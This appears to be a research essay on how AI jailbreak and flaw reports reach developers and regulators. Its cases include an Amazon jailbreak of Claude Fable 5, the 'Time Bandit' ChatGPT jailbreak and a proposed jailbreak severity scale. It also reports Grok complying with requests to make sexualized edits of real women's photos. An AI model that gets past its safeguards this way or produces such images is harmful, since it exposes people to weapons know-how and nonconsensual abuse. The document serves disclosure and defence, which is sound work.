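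Publication, or the prospect of it, is still the most likely reason the fix came in July. Nobody can observe what Cursor would have done otherwise, so estimating how much time this saved would require comparing many disclosures.

### The risk to users in the meantime

For roughly two weeks after July 14, Cursor users on Windows probably faced an attack that anyone could copy by renaming a file. Mindgard said Cursor had more than seven million active users but didn't estimate how many use Windows. On July 17, CISA recorded a demonstration of the attack but no real use of it. That is mildly reassuring, but it covers only the first three days.

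Users were already at risk before July 14 but didn't know it, and publication let them protect themselves. Mindgard advised people to open unfamiliar projects only in a disposable environment such as Windows Sandbox, and explained how companies could block the program from running in project folders. The Hacker News passed on advice from another security firm, Cymulate, to check downloaded projects for suspicious programs before opening them.

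Mindgard could have given much of this advice without publishing the whole attack. It could have warned users, without mentioning git.exe, that opening an untrusted project in Cursor on Windows could run hidden code. That would have justified the same precautions. The weakness was familiar from other Git tools, so a skilled attacker might have worked out the attack quickly, but less skilled attackers would have found it harder. However, a vaguer warning might have put less pressure on Cursor, and customers would have had no way to test their own machines.

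People who kept an older version remained at risk after the fix. Cursor didn't name a safe version until its August notice, and on July 28 the CVE record still listed only 3.2.16 as affected. VulnCheck's advisory listed that version and earlier ones. A company that automatically checked its computers against either list could have cleared a machine running 3.11.19, which was probably just as vulnerable.

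## Claude Fable 5, 2026: an executive's call that reached the government

In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury secretary about a jailbreak of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. About a day later, the model was offline for everyone. It returned on July 1 with a new safeguard against the technique. Jassy's route was fast compared with the seven months Mindgard spent trying to get an answer from Cursor, but few researchers could repeat it. People who read Amazon's report also disagreed about whether it described a danger.

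### June 9 to July 1

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, whose hacking skills Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use. It therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

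Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. The two men spoke the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

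Amazon shared its report with officials that night. At least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which doesn't name them.

On Friday at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval. US export rules treat access by a foreigner as an export even if the foreigner lives in the United States, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

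Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks were at an impasse. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. It did so after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The public got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

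### Conflicting accounts of the call and the order

It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered its warning. Herrera and Nolan cite two people familiar with Amazon for their account that Jassy raised the matter on an unrelated call. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that another source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a general opinion and Jassy then brought up the jailbreak unprompted. The difference matters to other researchers because a company that officials have already consulted doesn't need to persuade anyone to listen.

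The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours, starting early that day, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving any details of the threat. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead places the 90-minute deadline after the written order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Anthropic's side says Amodei and his colleagues were explaining why the finding was minor. An official who wanted the model offline might well have heard that explanation as a refusal.

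Officials may have had other reasons to act. Semafor reported that the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not determine the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

The administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before Jassy called, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), after learning that a foreign organization with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over military uses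 of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. Jassy's call seems to have triggered a decision that parts of the government already favored. The same call about a company on better terms with Washington might have led to a meeting instead.

### Disagreement over the danger

Anthropic said the finding was narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown. The company said that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

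On June 30, Anthropic gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned. But every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own weaker Haiku 4.5 and another developer's Kimi K2.7. This is good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

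Officials were more concerned about the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that the administration didn't consider other companies' models national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On this view, a weaker model's ability to produce the same output is not very reassuring. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards could be dangerous if attackers could widen it until they reached the abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release.

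Amazon's report was apparently not enough to establish whether the technique could uncover difficult, unknown vulnerabilities. The researchers had used software with known or deliberately planted ones, according to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no Mythos-level ability and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing before launch. The officials' concern was reasonable, but the published accounts contain no evidence from them that the gap in Fable 5's safeguards was any more serious.

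Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, wrote that review after Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She has co-written international standards for vulnerability disclosure and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. She thought Amazon had not found a jailbreak, because the model had only done what defenders need, which is to help them find and repair flaws in their own software. Removing that ability would make the model worse at defense. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so other specialists could not check her reading against the text.

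Anthropic's explanation differs slightly from hers. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Amazon's technique got the model to do something within that margin. This was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, because the safeguards were meant to block the request, but a minor one. Moussouris is more persuasive on whether the safeguards should block such work at all.

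### The new safeguard and its cost to defenders

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The change is close to a complete fix, and government pressure is the obvious explanation. The company had described the behavior as routine defensive work that other models could do, so it had little reason of its own to hurry.

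The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that the organizations that most need AI's help would suffer, because most would never qualify for Mythos. Attackers could meanwhile turn to other models, including foreign ones that US export controls don't cover.

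In October the company opened three levels of looser access for security professionals who pass its vetting. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) confirms that its general models still "block most cyber work". Amazon's report caused only part of this blocking, since the safety margin was already large at launch. Still, the fix may have hurt defenders more than attackers. A powerful enough complaint can force a company to make a change whether or not it makes anyone safer.

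The shutdown was also far broader than anything Jassy is known to have requested. He had expressed concern about every leading model, but the order applied to one company and cut off all its Fable 5 users. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls. They quote Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, who thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Nolan quotes another policy expert, Ben Murphy, who warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Mindgard could decide how much to publish and when, but Jassy had no such control once officials had the report.

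### How other researchers could use executive contacts

Amazon's researchers do not work for Anthropic, but their employer has a lot of influence there. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's chips, and Amazon was among the first companies to get Mythos for defensive use. These ties made Amazon's warning more credible, since an investor would seem to have little to gain from a shutdown of Anthropic's newest product. Sacks called the source of the finding a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. A graduate student with the same evidence would not have had Amazon's reputation or the scheduled call.

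It's also doubtful that Anthropic had rejected the report when Jassy made his call. The model had been public for only two days, barely the time CISA suggests for a first reply, and Herrera and Nolan do not report whether Anthropic had replied to Amazon by then. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access, but the source could have been describing Friday's calls. The case is therefore much better evidence of how quickly a well-connected company can escalate a report than of what works after a rejection.

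Most researchers would have to do this on a smaller scale and contact an executive at the developer, as Mindgard did with Cursor's security chief. That got Mindgard into the bug bounty but brought no visible progress on the flaw. A researcher with no business relationship has no way to make an executive pay attention.

Researchers might do better to approach a large customer, investor or cloud host of the developer. Such companies have security staff who can reproduce a finding, and they have reason to care if the flaw affects their own products. One of their executives could then call the developer. This is a guess based on a single unusual case. The researcher would also lose control of the report, as Jassy did.

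### The same week's claim on X

A pseudonymous researcher known as Pliny the Liberator took a more accessible route, announcing on X shortly after the launch that they had "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny claimed that the model had given useful information about cyberattacks, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and published screenshots and what appeared to be the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

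Anthropic responded when a journalist asked about the post. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said Pliny had talked the model out of its conversational refusals, a common weakness in language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers. Anthropic also said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that was already public. The company reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous material past its safeguards.

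| Fact | Amazon | Pliny the Liberator |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first report | Between June 9 and 11, 2026 | Shortly after launch on June 9, 2026 |
| Form of rejection | Disputed severity | Anthropic denied that it was a jailbreak of its safety systems |
| Route taken | Chief executive to the White House and Treasury | Public post on X, then press coverage |
| Time to a substantive reply | At most 3 days | Within days |
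| Time to a fix | 20 to 22 days, with the model offline from June 12 | No fix known |

Pliny's post on X got a detailed reply in the same week, which is more than Barton-Cooper got from xAI by email in ten months. But the post led to no known change to the model, even though Pliny claimed to cover more kinds of harm than Amazon's report did. This may be partly because Amazon documented its method well enough for Anthropic to test the same vulnerabilities on other models, while Pliny's screenshots left doubt about which model had written the answers.

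Better evidence can't explain the whole difference, though. Anthropic considered both findings minor and said both sets of results were available elsewhere, but it built a new safeguard for the finding that had reached the Treasury secretary.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four criteria:

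- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Suppose Dana, the hypothetical graduate student, finds a jailbreak that gets a public model to look for vulnerabilities when it should refuse. She tries it on ten open-source programs, and the model finds a serious vulnerability in each.

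The company first grades capability gain by giving the same ten programs to weaker public models. If they find all ten vulnerabilities, Dana's jailbreak scores zero, the grading stops and her report is CJS-0, however easy the technique is to use. If they find only six, and the other four would take an expert several days, the jailbreak scores above zero because it offers attackers something new. The score would be lower if the jailbroken model had also listed hundreds of false alarms, because an attacker would need expertise to pick out the real vulnerabilities.

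The technique's breadth also supports a higher level, since it works on ten programs and several kinds of vulnerability. It would score zero for breadth if it worked on only one vulnerability. Dana's prompt scores high for ease of weaponization because it usually succeeds on the first try and needs no special skill. But it scores zero for discoverability because she spent four months finding it and has told only the company.

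The company adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which it can raise but not lower. If one of the four harder vulnerabilities were critical and in software that millions of computers run, the company could raise the level for that reason alone. It could also raise the level if it had no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if an attacker could combine it with another known jailbreak.

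The scale would give researchers something specific to argue about after a rejection. Dana could ask which weaker model had found her four vulnerabilities. But posting a secret jailbreak on X raises its discoverability score to the maximum, so a researcher who thinks the company graded a report too low can raise the grade by publishing. Careful testing can also lower a grade, because someone who uses only known vulnerabilities, to avoid creating new dangers, will tend to find things that other models can find too. Based on Anthropic's description, Amazon's report would probably have been graded CJS-0.

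Delay can also lower the grade, because the company compares the jailbreak with the tools available when it does the assessment. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects it. Similarly, a report that waits six months for triage could get a lower grade because rival models have improved, even though the company left its users exposed in the meantime.

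Anthropic promises to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak at the most severe level, such as one that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. It sets no deadlines for lower levels. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it would not help grade Pliny's claims about explosives or an assistant's wrong medicine dose.

### Reporting a cyber jailbreak to Anthropic now

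Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. In its two announcements of the program, it invited security researchers in general and mentioned no NDA, unlike with its application-only bounty for universal jailbreaks. Reports of leaked system prompts, such as Pliny's, are outside the program's purpose because Anthropic publishes those prompts itself. The company is setting up a round-the-clock team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports.

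A report can now reach the government without a call like Jassy's. In June, Anthropic promised to notify officials when it identifies a significant jailbreak and to share its new safeguards with them for testing. A serious finding that a student submits through HackerOne could therefore reach the government, but only if Anthropic agrees that it is significant.

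## ChatGPT, January 2025: a journalist and a national coordinator carry the report

David Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher, had no contacts like Jassy's when he found a jailbreak of ChatGPT in November 2024. He tried to report it to OpenAI, CISA and the FBI without success. His report got through only after the news site BleepingComputer sent him to CERT/CC, the coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC published a notice about the flaw on January 30, 2025, but the jailbreak still worked that morning.

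### November 2024 to January 2025

Kuszmar found the flaw by accident while studying how GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, makes decisions. The jailbreak, which the press called "Time Bandit", got the model to give detailed instructions on weapons, nuclear topics and malware. Most of what is known about his search for help comes from his interview with BleepingComputer. Digitpatrox's *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics* reproduces that interview.

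He contacted OpenAI shortly after the discovery but couldn't reach anyone who would take the report, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. He was referred to Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's bug bounty, but decided the material was too sensitive to give to a third party. SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics* notes that OpenAI's bounty excluded jailbreaks, so a Bugcrowd report might not have helped anyway.

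CISA, the FBI and other government agencies didn't help either. Kuszmar said that for weeks "it felt like I was physically being crushed to death".

In December, BleepingComputer contacted OpenAI on Kuszmar's behalf and got no response. BleepingComputer then told him about VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for handling reports, and CERT/CC notified OpenAI on December 16. Kuszmar had already approached CISA, which sponsors CERT/CC's public notices, but apparently nobody there had directed him to CERT/CC.

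CERT/CC tested the jailbreak itself and got it to work several times in a row. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes ChatGPT deleting a prompt for violating the usage policies and then answering it anyway. One version of the attack worked without a login.

### Did OpenAI fix the flaw?

CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability", which could mean that the attack had become harder but was still possible. BleepingComputer retested the jailbreak around the time of publication and found that it still worked. SC Media dates that result to the morning of January 30.

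The only mitigation BleepingComputer could identify was that ChatGPT deleted some of the prompts. But CERT/CC had also seen prompts deleted in its own tests. It doesn't say when it ran them, so ChatGPT may have been deleting those prompts before OpenAI heard about the flaw. BleepingComputer also learned that OpenAI was still working on the problem and couldn't commit to a date for a full fix.

In its public statement, OpenAI thanked Kuszmar and said it was constantly making its models more robust, but it didn't mention any particular change. CERT/CC quoted this statement in its notice but also listed OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and recorded that it had received no vendor statement, perhaps because OpenAI never filled in the official field. Either way, readers can't use the notice to check what OpenAI had changed. There was no fix by January 30, and nobody seems to have published a later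 test.

Kuszmar's next report seems to have gone better. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published on April 25, covers several companies' services and credits Kuszmar with one jailbreak and another researcher, Jacob Liddle, with the other. This time CERT/CC wrote that various affected companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the attack. Companies may find it harder to ignore a coordinator when their competitors are responding, though one case isn't enough to show that.

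| Fact | ChatGPT jailbreak | Jailbreak of several services |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first report | November or December 2024 | Unknown |
| Form of rejection | Referral to a bounty that excluded jailbreaks, then silence | None known |
| Route taken | CISA, FBI, BleepingComputer, CERT/CC | CERT/CC |
| Time to a substantive reply | Unknown, but at most three months | Unknown |
| Time to a fix | No fix by January 30, 2025 | Unknown; CERT/CC reported changes in April 2025 |

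### How CERT/CC handles a report

CERT/CC has coordinated reports about ordinary software since 1988, and it takes reports about AI through the same web form. An official from its parent institute said in Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question* that CERT/CC shares information with more than 3,900 companies. A researcher who has no contacts can therefore use CERT/CC's contacts.

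CERT/CC's analysts try to verify a report and decide whether to take the case. They may decline even a valid report because the flaw isn't severe enough or the staff are too busy. If they accept, they contact the vendor and pass on the researcher's name unless the researcher objects.

CERT/CC then plans to publish 45 days after it first tried to reach the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. It introduced this deadline in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already hard for a large organization to meet and that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the repair requires a difficult change, such as revising a technical standard. OpenAI got the default 45 days, from December 16 to January 30.

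If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a patch where necessary and notifies other companies that build on the affected product. The vendor and the researcher usually see a draft of the public notice one or two weeks before it is published. A vendor that disagrees with the assessment can add its own statement to the notice. CERT/CC also arranges a CVE number for flaws that qualify, and can assign one itself if the vendor is authorized to but declines.

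If a vendor never replies, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to warn the companies that depend on the product, and then publishes without the vendor. It can't order a repair or fine anyone, but it can stop a vendor from keeping a flaw private by ignoring messages, as Cursor did for months with Mindgard's report. Mindgard published in July. If it had gone to CERT/CC when its bounty report ran into trouble in mid-January, and CERT/CC had taken the case, the default deadline would have fallen in early March.

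In return, researchers give CERT/CC the final say over how it handles the case, including whether it publishes. They still own the information and can publish it at any time, which leaves them much freer than the NDAs for private jailbreak bounties do. But the process is less private than Kuszmar might have wanted, because CERT/CC may share details before publication with trusted experts, its sponsors, other vendors and operators of critical infrastructure.

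### Why the process suits AI less well

CERT/CC acknowledges that AI doesn't always fit its process. Its *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* says that in conversations about AI it isn't always clear "what 'fixing' a vulnerability might mean". Its list of challenges began with a study of internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015, and CERT/CC later extended it to AI, so it is a summary of experience rather than a study of AI cases. Still, it describes Kuszmar's case well, since CERT/CC recorded the jailbreak as mitigated while a journalist could still use it.

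Analysts often can't see inside an AI system, and sometimes its developers can't explain its behavior either. If a jailbreak stops working, an outside tester may not know whether the company retrained the model or added a filter that a small change of wording would get around. Companies that build a product on somebody else's model also can't easily inspect it, and they may depend on a particular version.

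Many new vendors are also unprepared for reports from strangers. CERT/CC compares their reactions to the stages of grief, from denial through anger and bargaining to acceptance.

The deadline is also harder to justify here than for ordinary software, where users can protect themselves from a published flaw by installing an update or switching off a feature. Readers of the ChatGPT notice could do neither, and the people most at risk from weapons instructions may never have used ChatGPT. The notice mainly put pressure on OpenAI, and it outlined a method that still worked.

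CERT/CC's general argument for its deadline is that flaws often become public anyway, and that researchers who have no responsible way to disclose them feel forced to publish. That is a good reason to announce that a jailbreak exists, but a weaker one to describe how it works, since a notice without the method would have put OpenAI under much the same pressure.

Some outside testers now use different rules for different flaws. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance warning of flaws that could soon cause real harm and have a feasible technical fix. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* includes universal jailbreaks and serious weaknesses in safeguards against cyberattacks or biological weapons in this group. Most of the problems Transluce finds go into a separate category for behavioral flaws, which would probably include the medicine assistant's wrong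 dose.

### What a journalist can add

OpenAI ignored BleepingComputer's inquiry in December and sent a statement only after CERT/CC had taken up the case. Press offices usually have a reason to answer journalists, because the article may appear without the company's side of the story. In this case, the site helped Kuszmar most by telling him where else he could take his report.

BleepingComputer also tested the jailbreak and got ChatGPT to write instructions and code for malware, so readers did not have to rely on Kuszmar's account alone. Its later retest was even more valuable, because without it the public record would have contained only CERT/CC's statement that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw. Other researchers could ask a journalist to retest after the company announces a change.

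Finally, SC Media, heise online and others repeated the story, but there is no evidence that their coverage led OpenAI to do anything more. CERT/CC had reached the company six weeks earlier, so any changes OpenAI made before January 30 were probably due more to CERT/CC than to the articles.

Going to a journalist has risks too. BleepingComputer explained how the jailbreak worked and showed some of its results while people could still use it. Journalists aren't bound by CERT/CC's deadline, so researchers who want an embargo have to agree on one with the journalist before handing over the details.

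Journalists can also get the facts wrong. jericho.blog (2025) criticized Dark Reading and a law firm for failing to check whose product contained a supposed ChatGPT vulnerability. After such a mistake, a complaint can go to a company that can't fix the flaw and has an easy reason to dismiss the researcher.

Checking an official database isn't enough either. In *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, Constantin (2026) reported that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVE entries from a single source and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The entries had still reached the US government's vulnerability database, and one had the highest possible severity score. A CVE number helped Mindgard get attention, but a careful journalist would need to see the attack work, as BleepingComputer did.

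### FLARE-AI: one form for many recipients

Kuszmar spent weeks looking for someone to take his report. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to make that search easier. The open-source website, released on July 1, 2026, helps people write a report and send it to several organizations at once. It grew out of a 2025 paper that Longpre and Appel announced on behalf of 34 authors.

The design drew on the team's survey of 12 reporting systems and on interviews with 49 experts. Only three systems let people report anonymously, nine had a way to make a flaw public, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organizations. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same weakness. Researchers have to contact those competitors themselves, often by entering the same facts into several forms.

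FLARE-AI's form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, a compromise between recipients, who wanted more detail, and people filing reports, who wanted shorter forms. Most questions appear only when they're relevant. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it does involve such images, the site directs the person to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material.

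The other two answers determine the type of report. If Dana had found the wrong medicine dose before it hurt anyone, she would answer no to both, and her report would be about a hazard. Kuszmar's jailbreak would count as a vulnerability, because someone could misuse it. Both reports are in scope, though many company programs would reject them. The form also has separate questions about harm to individuals and to society, since an error that seems minor in one conversation can be serious across millions.

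The website then turns the answers into a file that other organizations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the product and the type of flaw. The person filing the report chooses which suggestions to accept, and can also download the file and send it themselves, without the site storing a copy.

People can already fill in the form, download a report and consult a guide to 15 reporting systems. But Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, describe the site as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organizations, which they don't name. For other recipients, the site lists where the report should go. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to fixing anything.

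The best-documented connection is to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* lists VINCE among the places FLARE-AI can send reports. CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review the reports and contact the affected companies if they think it warranted. This lets them check whether a flaw in one model also affects others, which a single researcher may lack the time or access to do. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called the project early-stage and said it depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

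Even full delivery would solve only part of Kuszmar's problem. FLARE-AI sends reports but doesn't grade them, which the proposed clearinghouse would do. It also doesn't prepare complaints in the formats that particular regulators require. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster triage.

It could also make triage harder. Security researchers warned the team that near-identical reports might flood the system, and suggested using software to recognize reports with similar meanings. The danger is greater now that AI can write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, because one false report could take up the time of a dozen organizations instead of one.

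## Grok's sexualized images, 2025–2026: public counts and regulators in several countries

Around New Year 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok posted millions of sexualized images on the social network X, many of them edited photos of real women. This was much harder to ignore than Kuszmar's jailbreak. Outside groups counted the images, and authorities in Europe, Asia and the United States acted within two weeks. X restricted Grok's account in two steps, but Grok's own app and website kept producing similar images. In December 2026 the European Commission still had not decided its case against X.

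### The warnings of 2025

In May 2025, Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, noticed X users replying to women's photos with requests such as "remove her clothes". Grok refused to show full nudity but posted edited pictures of the women in underwear or bikinis. *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X* (Maiberg, 2025) reported her finding on the news site 404 Media on May 6. X had not answered 404 Media's questions by then, according to Newcombe's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*. But Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* noted that Grok began refusing such requests after 404 Media's article. That one article seems to have been enough to prompt the change, but by December similar requests worked again.

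In August 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode that could show nudity. Fifteen consumer, privacy and child-safety groups signed the Consumer Federation of America's letter, *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025). When they tested the product on August 11, Spicy mode was not available for uploaded photos of real people, but it made nude videos from images Grok had generated, which could closely resemble real people. The groups warned that xAI could lift the limit on real photos at any moment, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

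They addressed the letter to law enforcers, not to xAI. The Consumer Federation of America lists 145 recipients: the attorneys general of all 50 states and Washington, D.C., the 93 US attorneys' offices and the Federal Trade Commission. Experts quoted in Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) said the company had ignored warnings, including this letter. The offices that received it did not act either, which is at least as striking. On January 5, 2026, the federation wrote to the authorities again, asking "If this does not lead to regulatory action, what will?" (*CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs*).

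Journalists did no better with xAI. When Reuters asked about sexualized images of children, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies". A BBC report carried by Dawn describes the same phrase as an automatic reply, so perhaps nobody at xAI had read the question. Barton-Cooper had earlier tried email, with no more success. Some headlines reported that Grok had apologized, but The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* pointed out that a chatbot's text is not a statement by the company.

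### How the images spread

By late December, anyone on X could tag Grok under a stranger's photo and get an edited version in the public replies. Requests rose sharply on December 31, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine. On January 6, X's head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the images.

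Reuters watched public requests to Grok for ten minutes on January 2 and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. One of the women affected was Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, who had posted a photo of herself in a red dress with her cat. When she protested on X, other users asked Grok for more explicit pictures of her. Mindgard and Kuszmar also took risks by going public, but neither was targeted with the flaw they reported.

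### Three estimates of the scale

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, published the first large count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on January 5, 2026. The study collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted between December 25 and January 1, without filtering for content, and used a Google AI model to classify them. About 53% showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar shares. But the collection was not exhaustive, and most of the period it covered came before the surge.

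Two larger estimates followed on January 22. For The New York Times, Conger and colleagues analyzed 525,000 images from the first week of January. They used one AI model to detect women and another to classify whether images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualized images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023 over an earlier study of X, randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualized, which implies about three million in the full set.

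Much of the gap between 1.8 million and three million probably comes from different definitions. CCDH included men and children, and it counted swimwear as revealing clothing. None of the three studies measured consent, so a man who asked to see himself in swimming trunks could have been counted. Bouchaud has the best indirect evidence on consent. About 95% of messages to Grok were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies someone else had written the original post. However, these figures cover all messages to Grok, including ordinary questions.

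The numbers for children are the least certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample had so few, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for mistakes in judging age. Bouchaud identified 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire among 20,000 images. At that rate, CCDH's total would be about 7,000, although the two groups used different dates and definitions.

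People sometimes repeat the Center for Countering Digital Hate's (CCDH) estimate of 23,000 images as if it were an exact minimum. For example, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH had estimated the number of sexualized images of children under a broad definition, and had not judged whether each one was illegal.

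### Which restriction followed which pressure

X made its two main changes within a week of each other, while several governments were pressuring it. Most of the dates below come from the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

| Date in January 2026 | Outside pressure | Response by X or Musk |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Reuters publishes its count; France opens an investigation; India writes to X | Musk warns users against making illegal content |
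| 5–8 | First AI Forensics count; Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacts X; the European Commission orders X to keep its Grok documents | None known |
| 8–9 | Ofcom's deadline expires on January 9 | X limits Grok's image tools to paying users |
| 12 | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok; Ofcom opens a formal investigation | None known |
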